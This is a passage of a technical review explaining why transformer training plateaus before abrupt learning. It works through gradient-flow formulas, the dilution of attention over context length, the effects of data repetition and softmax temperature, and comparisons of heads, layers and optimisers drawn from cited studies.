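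### Products of small weights

With separate matrices, an attention logit is a product of queries and keys. The gradient for a query contains the keys as a factor, and the gradient for a key contains the queries:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ik}}\, k_k$$

If both start small, both gradients are small, even when the signal at the logit is strong. The output-value weights multiply the result again.

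Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, calculate the resulting delay for linear attention, building on the work of Yedi Zhang and colleagues. Their network sees pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, which changes from one sequence to the next, and must apply the rule to a new input. They study gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They also assume that each head starts out aligned with one direction in the input data, with its query, key and value weights all at the same small size $\varepsilon$. The three then stay equal, and their common size $v$ grows as

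$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2\left(\lambda^2 - \lambda \hat\lambda\, v^3\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the direction, meaning how much the inputs vary along it, and $\hat\lambda$ is a related quantity that determines where growth stops. While $v$ is small the second term hardly matters, and the equation has a simple solution:

$$v(t) \approx \frac{1}{1/\varepsilon - \lambda^2 t}, \qquad \text{so the plateau lasts about } \frac{1}{\lambda^2 \varepsilon}$$

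With $\lambda = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the plateau lasts about 100 units of time. The weights take half of that time to grow from 0.01 to 0.02. At time 90 they are still only 0.1, and their product, which affects the output, is 0.001. In the last tenth of the plateau, $v$ grows to nearly its final size of about 1. The loss curve therefore has the same shape as in abrupt learning, although neither the data nor the equation changes when the loss drops. Starting at 0.005 doubles the plateau to about 200.

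The wait is much shorter when only two small numbers multiply each other, as in the toy model with $a$ and $b$ that Singh and colleagues used. Dragutinović and colleagues also give the exact solution for that case. If the product of the two weights is $\sigma$ and its final value is $s$, then

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{s}{1 + \left(\dfrac{s}{\sigma(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2st}}$$

With $s = 1$ and both weights starting at 0.01, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.0001, and the product reaches one half at time 4.6. Starting both weights at 0.005 delays this only to 5.3. With two factors, the product grows exponentially from the start, so the wait depends on the logarithm of the initial weight size $\varepsilon$. With three factors, each weight's growth rate depends on the product of two other small numbers, and the wait depends on $1/\varepsilon$. With four equal factors, one for each matrix in an attention layer, the same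 reasoning gives a wait of about $1/(2\varepsilon^2)$ when $s = 1$.

| Small weights multiplied together | Wait when each starts at 0.01 | Wait when each starts at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Three | about 100 | about 200 |
| Four | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |

Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, a plateau starting from 0.01 would last about 10,000 steps with three factors and about 460 with two.

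The all-zero network is a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss falls in some directions further out. A network that starts near it takes a long time to leave. It may then learn one head and approach another saddle point, where learning slows again while the next head is still small. This pattern, called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, produces a loss curve with several steps. The network learns stronger directions first. From the same initial size, a direction with $\lambda = 0.5$ would take four times as long as one with $\lambda = 1$.

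*Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) also finds that learning time falls with the square of a direction's strength, and links the plateaus partly to slow escape from saddle points near zero. It shows a similar loss curve for a transformer learning modular arithmetic. The resemblance is at most suggestive, because many mechanisms could produce a curve with flat stretches and sudden drops.

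The $1/(\lambda^2\varepsilon)$ formula may not hold for softmax attention. When the query-key weights are zero, linear attention outputs zero, so none of the three factors can grow without the other two. Softmax attention with zero logits still outputs the average of the values, and the output-value weights can learn from that average while the query-key weights are still tiny.

*Focus and Dilution* (2026) proves something close to this for a simplified transformer. Starting from weights of size $\varepsilon$, the other weights align with the statistics of the data in a time proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The query-key weights stay near their initial size during this time, because at zero their gradient has no first-order term. Once the output-value weights provide a steady signal, the query and key weights again act as a pair of multiplied factors and should grow exponentially at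 a rate set by that signal. So small weights alone need not cause a very long delay in softmax attention, provided the average gives the output-value weights a useful signal.

Gopalani and Hu used linear attention for most of their runs, so the formula for three or more factors is more relevant to those runs. But they trained with Adam, which, unlike gradient flow, enlarges the steps for weights whose gradients are consistently small. One could test the formula on the moving-window sum by halving the initial size of the attention weights and seeing whether the plateau doubles in length or barely changes.

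### Earlier observations of the same order

Researchers observed that attention learns more slowly than other weights before anyone proved that it must. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) studied attention in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*. They proposed that a translation model first learns which words translate which because the words appear in the same sentence pairs, and that this knowledge then guides attention.

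To test this, they fixed attention at an even spread and trained everything else. For each output word, they then measured how well the network would predict it if it attended to each input word alone. In one German-English dataset, the input word that a normally trained model attended to most ranked in the top 5 per cent by this measure in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent by chance. The network had therefore learned something about where attention should go, even though its own attention was fixed.

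They also removed this early knowledge, using a copying task in which every input was a reordering of the same 40 words. Every word appeared with every other word equally often, so an even average carried no information. Out of 20 random starts, some runs failed to learn to copy and others took longer. When each input used 40 words out of a vocabulary of 60, all 20 runs succeeded. The early knowledge therefore helps a great deal, but it isn't necessary, since some runs learned the harder version without it.

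Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues saw the same order in transformers in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023). According to Han and Ghoshdastidar, the network learned general statistics about which token follows which faster than it learned an induction head. Bietti and colleagues also showed that training could build the induction head one matrix at a time, starting with the output matrix and then the two key matrices. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) analyses a one-layer model with all weights starting at zero. The feed-forward weights learn first and the value weights learn second, while attention stays close to $1/T$ on every token.

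### Why some tasks wait longer than others

A weak early training signal explains why attention starts late on nearly any task. It explains why the delay differs between tasks only if the output-value weights can learn more from some tasks than from others before attention has formed.

Copying and the moving-window sum differ in this way. Suppose a network sees 16 random numbers from 1 to 16 as an unordered collection, as it would if attention were spread evenly. About six of the sixteen numbers will be missing from a typical input. In a copying task, the network can rule out the missing numbers at every output. As it learns to do so, its output-value weights learn to connect each input number with the same output number, which is necessary for attention to start forming. In the moving-window sum, the unordered collection is almost useless because any of 120 pairs could be the right one,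 and their sums cover nearly every remainder modulo 17. The signal for attending to one number of a pair also depends on the later layers already making some use of the other.

This fits Gopalani and Hu's finding that copying and reversing have only very brief plateaus. It also gives "complexity" a more specific meaning, as how much a network can learn about the answer before it attends to the right positions.

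Snell and colleagues report a counterexample, though. They compared copying 40 words with rearranging them according to a fixed random order. With attention held uniform, the network gains exactly the same early knowledge from both tasks, since the output contains the same words. Their model always learned to copy perfectly within 300 iterations, but it always failed to learn the rearrangement. They attribute this to the LSTM, which can easily move attention steadily from left to right. Transformers don't have that bias, but the explanation implies that the time to learn a map also depends on how easily the architecture can express it. The gradient for a single logit does not capture this, because it is calculated as if training could change each logit independently.

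The plateau formula depends on the task through $\lambda$. In the regression problem, $\lambda$ comes directly from how the inputs vary, but copying and modular addition have no obvious equivalent. The number of tokens is easier to measure, and it enters the logit gradient directly through $1/T$. Zucchet and colleagues study its effect in *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), using a model that reduces the learning of attention to two variables.

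## How context length and data dimension lengthen the plateau

When attention starts out uniform over $T$ tokens, a single relevant token receives only $1/T$ of the weight. To work out how much delay this causes, Zucchet and colleagues designed a task for *The emergence of sparse attention* whose difficulty depends on the context length $T$ and the data dimension $d$, the number of entries in each token's vector.

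### One relevant token among many

Each input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors, all of length about 1. The correct output is

$$y^* = W^* x_T$$

where $W^*$ is a fixed matrix that the network has to discover. Only the last token, $x_T$, matters, so the network must learn to attend to that token and to apply the right matrix to it.

The simplified attention layer computes

$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t x_t$$

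The attention weights $\alpha_t$ come from a softmax over $T$ trainable logits, one for each position. There are no queries or keys, so the layer can learn to favour a position but can't respond to what a token contains. The logits and $W$ all start at zero.

The irrelevant positions then keep equal logits throughout training, and $W$ remains a multiple of $W^*$, so two numbers describe the whole network. The output weight $w$ measures how much of $W^*$ the layer has learned, and should end up at $\sqrt d$. The attention advantage $\Delta a$ is the relevant token's logit minus the logit of any other token. It fixes the attention $\alpha$ on the relevant token:

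$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (T-1)e^{-\Delta a}}$$

The remaining error is $E = \sqrt d - \alpha w$. Under gradient flow, with the loss averaged over all possible inputs, the two numbers change at these rates:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{d}\left(\alpha E - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{T-1}\,w\right)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,w}{d}\left(E + \frac{1-\alpha}{T-1}\,w\right)$$

The first equation multiplies the error by $\alpha$ because the relevant token reaches $W$ with a weight of only $\alpha$. The last term comes from the irrelevant tokens, which reduce $w$ by adding noise to the output.

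In the second equation, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is the softmax factor from the logit gradient. The factor $w$ appears because extra attention doesn't help until the layer can use what it reads. In the bracket, $E$ is the benefit of reading more of the relevant token. The other term, which is much smaller at first, is the benefit of reading less noise.

The output weight $w$ starts at zero, so attention doesn't change at first. Initially, $w$ grows at a rate of $1/(\sqrt d\,T)$, or about 0.00024 for $d = 64$ and $T = 512$. Once $w$ is above zero, attention starts to grow too, and each then speeds up the other. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that learning happens in the same order for detecting a symbol.

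Zucchet and colleagues compared the two equations' predictions with five runs of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, using random starting weights, batches of 32 and $T = d = 256$. The runs followed the predicted curves closely.

### How long the plateau lasts

Near the start, $\alpha$ is roughly $(1 + \Delta a)/T$ and the noise terms hardly matter. Writing $r$ for $1/(\sqrt d\,T)$, the equations become

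$$\frac{dw}{dt} = r(1 + \Delta a), \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = r w$$

and their solution is $w = \sinh(rt)$ and $\Delta a = \cosh(rt) - 1$. Both soon grow exponentially at rate $r$. The loss starts at one half and follows

$$L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - r\sinh(2rt)\big)$$

Setting this equal to $\frac{1}{2}(1-\varepsilon)$ gives the time at which the loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$:

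$$t_\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\text{arcsinh}\big(\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\big) \approx \frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\ln\big(2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\big)$$

The escape time is therefore the square root of $d$, times $T$, times a logarithm. The $T$ comes from the diluted attention. The $\sqrt d$ comes from the matrix, because a random vector divides its length among $d$ directions, and each example carries little information about any one of them. (The main text of the paper omits the 2 inside the logarithm, but the appendix has it.)

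This formula approximates the scaling well but overestimates the length of the plateau. For $d = 64$ and $T = 512$, it predicts that the loss takes about 18,000 units of time to fall by 80 per cent, but in simulations of the toy model the plateau is about a third as long. The linear approximation breaks down once $rt$ reaches about 1, when the loss has fallen by only 0.1 per cent. After that, attention grows much faster than $1 + \Delta a$.

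A better estimate uses $\alpha \approx e^{\Delta a}/T$, which holds for as long as $\alpha$ is small. Dividing one equation by the other then gives $\Delta a = w^2/2$, so

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = r e^{w^2/2}, \qquad t_{\text{plateau}} \approx \frac{1}{r}\int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\sqrt d\,T \approx 1.25\,\sqrt d\,T$$

The estimate no longer contains a logarithm, and for the same example it is about 5,100 units of time. It also shows why the loss drops so suddenly. Nine-tenths of the way through the plateau, attention on the relevant token has only risen from 0.2 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. At 99 per cent of the way, attention is about 5 per cent and the loss has fallen by less than 4 per cent. Nearly all the improvement comes in the last 50 or so units of time.

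Zucchet and colleagues measured the plateau in simulations as the time until the loss reached a fifth of its starting value. They also tried putting copies of the relevant token at several positions. With $B$ copies, their fitted law is

$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 1.51\; T^{0.99}\, B^{-0.99}\, d^{0.49}$$

The exponents are almost exactly 1 for context length and 1/2 for dimension. If the logarithm applied over the whole plateau, both would be about a tenth higher.

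For $d = 64$, $T = 512$ and a single relevant token, the fitted law gives a plateau of about 5,600 units of time. Doubling the context to 1,024 tokens lengthens it to about 11,100. If four of those 1,024 tokens are copies of the relevant one, the plateau shortens to about 2,800, the same as for one relevant token among 256.

After the drop, attention changes more slowly than the output weight. The output weight quickly settles at the best value for the current attention, which is slightly above $\sqrt d$ while some attention still falls on irrelevant tokens. But $\alpha$ would reach exactly 1 only if $\Delta a$ grew forever, and the gradient of $\Delta a$ keeps shrinking. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) links this kind of slow sharpening to how large language models improve, with a loss that follows a power law in training time with exponent one third.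 The escape time covers only the wait before the drop, so we can't use it to predict how long a network takes to perfect its attention map.

### The same task in a full transformer

The toy model leaves out most of a transformer, so Zucchet and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with four heads per layer, using Adam. They put the relevant token at a random position in each sequence and added an entry to each token's vector marking whether it was relevant. The network therefore had to find the relevant token by its content.

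The loss again stayed on a plateau and then dropped sharply, but the fitted law was different:

$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.76\; d^{1.29}\, T^{0.80}\, B^{-0.80}$$

In the transformer, doubling the context length lengthens the plateau by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2 in the toy model. Doubling the data dimension lengthens it by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.4 in the toy model. Dimension therefore has a larger effect than context length in the transformer, while the reverse is true in the toy model.

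Further runs varied the network, the optimiser and the information available about the relevant token.

| Setting | Exponent of $T$ | Exponent of $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| One layer, one head, Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| One layer, one head, stochastic gradient descent | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Marked token, random position | 0.58 | 1.31 |
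| Marked token, fixed position | 0.29 | 1.22 |
| Unmarked token, fixed position | 0.30 | 1.21 |

Power laws describe this task well, since each one fits its own data very closely. But the exponents are not fixed properties of attention, so predicting a plateau in a new setting would first require measuring them there.

The last three rows bear directly on algorithmic tasks. Doubling the context lengthened the plateau by about 23 per cent when the relevant token was always in the same place, and by about 50 per cent when only the marker identified it. Adding the marker when the position was already fixed made almost no difference. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the network ends up not using it because position gives a stronger signal.

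The toy model also learns a position, yet its plateau grows almost in proportion to $T$. So the gap between 0.99 and 0.30 must come from other differences, such as the use of Adam or how a transformer represents positions. The moving-window sum is also a positional task, but it is slightly harder because the correct positions shift by one with each output.

### Two attention patterns in associative recall

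In associative recall, the network sees a list of token pairs, then the first token of one pair again, and has to give its partner. After D Q, M B, R F and then M, the answer is B. The pairs change with every sequence, so the network can't memorise them. It needs an induction head like the one Singh and colleagues studied, in which one attention layer links each partner to the token before it and a later layer finds the right partner.

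Zucchet and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on this task and measured the number of steps until accuracy reached 5 per cent:

$$T_{\text{plateau}} = 0.55\; N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\, N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

Here $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the vocabulary size, which plays a role similar to that of the data dimension, and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ is the number of pairs in the context. Doubling the vocabulary size makes the plateau 1.7 times as long, while doubling the number of pairs makes it 4.8 times as long.

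They hypothesize that the exponent is high because the network has to learn two sparse attention patterns together. Each pattern gives little signal until the other has started to form, so the two dilutions multiply. In their runs, both patterns did sharpen at the same time, with a single drop in the loss. They suggest that the vocabulary exponent is lower because the network's skip connections, which carry each token's vector past a layer unchanged, contribute much of the output.

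*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel et al., 2025) later supported this idea with a proof for a simplified two-layer transformer on a similar task with $N$ pairs. When the weights start at zero, training on average changes only 19 combinations of them, and three of these are enough to form the induction head. One controls the output, and the other two each control one attention layer. When only those three can learn, the time until all of them have formed grows as $N^2$.

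The output weight forms first. This takes time proportional to $N$ because the correct label's share of untrained attention's output is proportional to $1/N$. The second attention layer then has to find the correct label by the item it belongs to. The untrained first layer attaches that item to the label with a strength proportional to $1/N$, and the second layer's uniform attention dilutes the signal by another factor of $N$. Once the second layer has formed, the first gets a strong signal and forms quickly.

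The proof assumes gradient flow and mutually orthogonal vectors. It also assumes that the query always matches the last pair, but the position vectors are random, so the network still can't succeed by attending to a fixed position. The result therefore concerns a content-based rule, which the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues can't express. The proof gives an exponent of 2, close to the measured 2.25.

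Part of the measured exponent might come from differences in learning rate. For these runs, Zucchet and colleagues chose among three learning rates, because larger vocabularies and more pairs needed smaller ones. A smaller learning rate lengthens a plateau counted in steps, even if the task gets no harder.

A network may learn a task that needs several attention patterns in stages, rather than after one long plateau. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, the heads first compete for the dominant pattern and then specialise one after another.

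The exponent for vocabulary size varies between tasks even more than the exponent for context length. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026), networks learn artificial languages whose sequences are four symbols long. With a dense grammar, a network first learns to predict the fourth symbol from the third, and starts using the first two only after a long plateau. The time to the first stage grows in proportion to the vocabulary size, and the time to the second grows with its cube. With a sparse grammar there is no plateau, and the learning time grows only as the vocabulary size to the power 0.44. Since the context stays at four tokens throughout, dilution over a long context can't explain why the plateau lengthens as the vocabulary grows.

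### Repeated data

If dilution causes the delay, repeating the relevant information should shorten it. Zucchet and colleagues distinguish repetition within a context from repetition across training examples. Their slides for *The emergence of sparse attention* illustrate the difference with Harry Potter, whose name appears many times within one chapter and more often than Sirius Black's across the whole series.

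Repetition within a context gives the relevant token more attention from the start. In the toy model, $B$ copies shorten the plateau by almost a factor of $B$. This gain depends on the reduced equations' assumption that the copies share one attention advantage, which collects the training signal from all of them. If each copy's logit learned separately, the calculation that gave $1.25\sqrt d\,T$ would give a gain of only $\sqrt B$, so four copies would halve the plateau instead of quartering it. In a real transformer, the same query-key weights score every copy, which makes the larger gain more plausible. The fitted laws can't distinguish between the two gains, because the fit uses only the ratio $T/B$ and never estimates a separate exponent for $B$.

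Repeated copies of one token also differ from several tokens that the network must combine, because the network can use any copy of a repeated token but needs both numbers in a sum. Gopalani and Hu found that the moving-window sum is slower to learn than copying, although based on sparsity alone the sum should be quicker, since its correct map is less sparse. The law also has no term for what the network must compute from the tokens it reads. For inputs of the same size, it predicts the same plateau for copying, reversing and any other task that reads one token per output.

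Repetition across examples works through the output weights. In the toy task, Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant token with one particular vector in a fraction $p$ of the sequences. The part of $W$ that handles this vector gets more practice and learns early. Attention then has a reason to move to the relevant position, and once it moves, the rest of $W$ learns faster too. The plateau length becomes proportional to

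$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

With $d = 64$, using the repeated vector a fifth of the time shortens the plateau by a factor of about 1.8. With $d = 1{,}024$ the factor is about 6.4, because there is more of the matrix to learn, so learning one part early helps more. When the repeated vector is always used ($p = 1$), the formula no longer depends on $d$, because the network only has to learn how to handle one vector.

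The benefit is temporary because, after the drop, the network still has to learn the rest of the matrix from the remaining examples, which takes longer than it would have with varied data. Full transformers on this task also learned sooner with repetition across examples, but no power law fitted their plateaus well.

In associative recall, models tested on data without repetition acquired the ability up to about four times sooner when training repeated tokens within the context, and about twice as soon when it repeated them across examples. The first gain is smaller than the power law would suggest. If two copies were equivalent to half as many pairs, they alone would shorten the plateau by a factor of 4.8. Repeating the query token probably helps only one of the two attention patterns, because the other layer still has to link each partner to the token before it.

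Too much repetition led to overfitting. When the query appears several times in the context, the network can often find the answer by choosing the most frequent partner, but this shortcut fails when nothing repeats. Repetition always sped up learning on the training data, but heavy repetition lowered test accuracy. In some of these runs, test accuracy began to rise again late in training, which resembles grokking. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this recovery to the few unrepeated examples left in the training data.

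Other researchers have found similar speed-ups. Zucchet and colleagues cite work by François Charton and Julia Kempe in which transformers learned certain arithmetic tasks much faster when some examples were shown more often than others. *Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) reports that repeating a smaller dataset can speed up learning and attributes the effect to biases in the sample. Since several explanations predict faster learning from repeated data, a speed-up alone is weak evidence for the attention account. A stronger test would measure whether attention to the relevant token also rises earlier.

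### When a longer context helps

In natural text, longer contexts can make attention patterns form sooner. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models with different context lengths and batch sizes and recorded when induction heads appeared. The number of training steps was proportional to

$$\text{batch size}^{-0.37} \times \text{context length}^{-0.62}$$

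Doubling the context cut the number of steps by about 35 per cent, but each step covered twice as many tokens, so the model needed about 30 per cent more text in total. Model size made no significant difference.

Aoyama and colleagues consider this consistent with Zucchet and colleagues' findings. A longer context makes the relevant token harder to find, but in language modelling it also provides more predictions to learn from at each step and more repeated word pairs. In their experiments, these benefits outweighed the added difficulty. Induction heads never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, perhaps because such short passages rarely repeat a pair. When they varied only the share of passages with repeated pairs, the heads appeared at about the same time, but more repetition made them strengthen faster.

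They also saw signs that induction heads might appear later again at the longest contexts. They suggest that the two benefits may level off while retrieval keeps getting harder, but call this only a plausible explanation. Baherwani and colleagues likewise found that context length had the most influence on the plateau in cellular automata, although a longer context sometimes shortened it.

The tasks of Zucchet and colleagues isolate the effect of a longer context because each sequence has only one answer, whatever its length. The moving-window sum falls between those tasks and natural text. Doubling its input length doubles the number of tokens to search, but it also doubles the number of outputs, each of which trains the network on the same addition. Its plateau may therefore grow more slowly with context length than the toy model predicts.

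## How softmax, attention heads and optimisers change the delay

The length of a plateau depends on the model and the training method as well as the task. On one image task, a small change to the softmax formula cut the average wait from 207 passes through the training data to 28.

### The softmax explanation

Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, attributed the long plateaus they saw on two-step tasks to softmax. In their main task, each image has four quarters, two with handwritten digits and two with items of clothing. If the digits match, the network must name the item at the top right, and otherwise the one at the bottom left. The network is trained only on the final answer, so it has to learn on its own that the digits matter.

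A vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, soon learned to recognise clothing but chose between the two items at random. Most runs later improved suddenly on both training and validation data. A ResNet, a type of image network without attention, learned both steps straight away.

The transformer had the information it needed, since a simple classifier could read the digits from the vectors in every layer. In failed runs, however, the classifier could not read off which item to name. The attention maps in these runs gave more weight to the clothing and small, nearly equal weights to the digits. Gradients for the query and key weights were also 3 to 10 times smaller than those for the value weights. This fits the fact that the gradient for a single attention logit is proportional to the attention the token already receives.

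Most of the remedies they tried change the temperature $\tau$, the number that divides the dot products before softmax. It is normally $\sqrt{d_k}$, which was 8 in this network. If two dot products are 8 and 0, a temperature of 8 gives attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while a temperature of 1/3 gives the first token practically all the weight. NormSoftmax sets the temperature automatically by dividing the dot products by their standard deviation whenever that is smaller than the usual temperature, which amplifies small differences between them.

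They also tried rescaling the gradients of the query, key and value weights to the same size and lengthening the warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises. In a harder version of the task, the digit and the clothing in each row swap places at random.

| Change | Main task: successful runs | Average epoch of the jump | Harder task: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 10 | 207 | 0 of 4 |
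| Longer warm-up | 8 of 10 | 206 | 1 of 4 |
| Rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119 | 0 of 4 |
| Temperature of 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 67 | 1 of 4 |
| Temperature rising from 1/3 to 8 | 10 of 10 | 74 | 1 of 4 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 | 3 of 4 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The averages leave out failed runs, which often failed only because training stopped too soon, since all runs of the unmodified network succeeded when trained for 3,000 epochs.

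Rescaling the gradients helped on the main task but not on the harder one. It was also sensitive to the learning-rate schedule, succeeding in 5 of 36 runs across nine schedules, compared with 4 for the unmodified network and all 36 for NormSoftmax. Hoffmann and colleagues explain that the gradient for the key weights came mostly from the clothing, so enlarging the gradient mainly taught the network to attend to the clothing better. The gradient's direction was therefore a problem as well as its size.

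The same remedies helped on a small algorithmic task. A one-layer transformer received four numbers and had to copy the third if exactly one of the first two was even, and the fourth otherwise. It learned the task in three of five runs with ordinary softmax and in all five with NormSoftmax.

These results show that the attention calculation affects the delay, but they don't show that softmax causes it. The temperature also divides the gradients for the queries and keys, so lowering $\tau$ from 8 to 1/3 makes those gradients 24 times larger for the same signal at the logits. It also gives the same starting map as making the query and key weights about five times larger. If small query-key weights caused the delay, lowering the temperature would therefore also help, and dividing by a smaller number would strengthen linear attention in the same way.

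### Plateaus without softmax

Removing softmax is a more direct test. Training on the moving-window sum still plateaus with linear attention, so softmax can't be the only cause of the delay. But Gopalani and Hu found a longer plateau with softmax, which suggests that softmax adds to an existing delay.

The factor $A_{ik}$ in the logit gradient could explain the extra delay, because linear attention doesn't have it. But removing softmax also lets the attention map's entries take any size or sign. This changes how strongly the layer's output responds to its inputs, which changes how fast the output-value weights learn. Comparing softmax with linear attention doesn't separate these effects.

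Gopalani and Hu also varied the network's size and saw abrupt learning with two, four and six layers and with several heads. Narrower networks, which represent each token with 64 or 128 numbers, took longer to learn the task. Zucchet and colleagues found that a higher data dimension lengthened the plateau. These findings are compatible because raising the data dimension gives the network more to learn, while widening the network adds capacity without changing the task.

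### Vanishing gradients at initialisation

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) give a more exact version of the small-gradient argument in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*. They calculated the size of the query and key gradients before any training, in the limit of very long sequences. The gradients vanish if all the token vectors entering the attention layer are identical, or if attention is nearly uniform.

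Both conditions follow from the earlier formula for the logit gradient. If all tokens are identical, the difference $h_k - \bar h_i$ between a token's vector and the average is zero. If attention is uniform, the factor $A_{ik}$ is $1/T$, which shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer.

Whether attention starts out uniform depends on the size of the initial query and key weights. In long sequences, attention is spread across all the tokens if the weights are below a sharp threshold. Above it, each position attends to a few tokens that the random weights happen to favour, whether or not they are useful.

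Starting above the threshold avoids the vanishing gradients, but it makes training worse. Giorlandino and Goldt trained one-layer transformers to fill in missing words in short stories. The models that learned well started with small weights and spread-out attention. With large weights, attention quickly became stuck on a few tokens. Lowering the temperature may therefore help only up to a point, since it has the same effect at the start of training as larger weights.

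Networks with small weights can learn because skip connections bypass the attention layer. The token embeddings receive a gradient through these connections in the first training step, even if the query and key weights receive almost none. As the embeddings change, the tokens lose the regular arrangement that the calculation assumes, so the theorem applies only at initialisation. It helps explain why attention starts slowly, but it can't predict how long the plateau lasts.

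The identical-token condition also doesn't match the representation collapse in Gopalani and Hu's one-layer network, because that collapse arose in the attention layer, not before it. But in a deeper network, later attention layers could receive vectors that an earlier layer had already made similar.

### More heads and more layers

Extra heads give a network more chances to find the right map. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the linear-map task, each output bit depends on a fixed selection of input bits, usually three of sixteen. In the cellular-automaton task, each cell depends on a window of three cells in the previous row.

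On both tasks, networks with more heads reached a lower final loss. Final loss doesn't measure the plateau directly, but it is informative about delay on the linear-map task because the network learns the outputs one at a time, with a sudden drop in loss for each. A lower loss after a fixed number of steps therefore usually means that the network has learned more outputs.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of finding a useful pattern. If that chance were 10 per cent by a certain step, at least one of eight heads would have found the pattern by then 57 per cent of the time. The heads may not be fully independent, though, because two heads learned the pattern together in one of the drops they examined.

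Adding heads usually also makes a network wider, so another test kept the total width at 128, which meant that adding heads made each one smaller. Even with 128 heads of one dimension each, the network learned the linear-map task quickly. It was much slower on cellular automata, probably because its heads were too small to carry information about which of many possible rules applied.

The image task of Hoffmann and colleagues shows a similar trend, although with only four runs per setting. No runs succeeded with two heads, two runs succeeded with four heads, and three succeeded with six heads. A network with six heads and fewer layers succeeded in all four runs, but the same design failed on other tasks.

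Extra layers can help or hurt, depending on the task. A one-layer transformer reliably learned the linear-map task, while networks with eight or twelve layers failed to solve it within 10,000 steps. On cellular automata with many possible rules, more layers consistently led to faster learning and a lower final loss. Baherwani and colleagues think stacking attention layers makes a single sparse pattern harder to express, while working out the active rule takes several steps of computation.

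Larger Pythia language models also acquired the tested capabilities earlier on average. Having more heads could be part of the reason, but these models also differ in depth and width. Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of model size on when induction heads appear.

### MLP-Mixer and other alternatives to attention

MLP-Mixer has no queries or keys. It combines information across positions using a small network whose weights are the same for every input. On the linear-map task, Baherwani and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer learned about ten times faster than a transformer. When they doubled the input from 16 bits to 32, MLP-Mixer still made progress while the transformer stayed on its initial plateau.

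MLP-Mixer can adjust the link between two positions directly. A transformer has to adjust query and key weights, which affect many links at once and whose gradients depend on each other. Part of the delay on this task may therefore come from the way attention represents a map. But MLP-Mixer's mixing step is also a nonlinear network, so it can calculate with several bits as it combines them. MLP-Mixer could be faster because it learns sooner which bits to use or because it learns the calculation more easily.

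On cellular automata, MLP-Mixer did worse than the transformer. The rule uses the same window of cells at every position, but MLP-Mixer has to learn that window separately for each one. Attention can express the window once, as the cell above and its neighbours, and apply it throughout the row.

Removing attention isn't enough to make learning faster. Recurrent models read a sequence in order and update an internal memory instead of using attention. Baherwani and colleagues also tried five of these, including Mamba and RWKV, and all five did worse than the transformer on both tasks.

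### SGD, Adam and Muon

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. If the gradients for the query and key weights are small, their steps are small too. Adam adjusts for this by dividing the recent average gradient $\bar g$ by the square root of the recent average squared gradient:

$$\text{change in weight} \approx -\eta\, \frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}}}$$

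Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. A weight whose gradient is always 0.001 moves by $\eta$ at each step, just as it would if the gradient were always 1. If the gradient alternates between 0.001 and −0.001, its average is near zero and the weight hardly moves.

Adam can therefore compensate for gradients that are small but consistent. It helps much less when gradients point in different directions on different examples, as the attention gradients do while the output-value weights are still random. This may be why Gopalani and Hu still saw a plateau with Adam.

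Their learning rate also limits how fast the map can form. At 0.0001, Adam typically moves a weight by at most about 0.01 in a hundred steps, so part of a hundred-step plateau could be the time the weights need to move far enough.

A plateau also appeared with SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, and lower rates typically made it much longer. The learning rates for SGD and Adam differ by a factor of 1,000 and work differently, so step counts are a poor guide to which optimiser suits the task better.

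The optimiser can also change how the delay depends on the task. In the one-layer transformer of Zucchet and colleagues, doubling the context length made the plateau about 2.1 times as long with SGD, but only 1.5 times as long with Adam.

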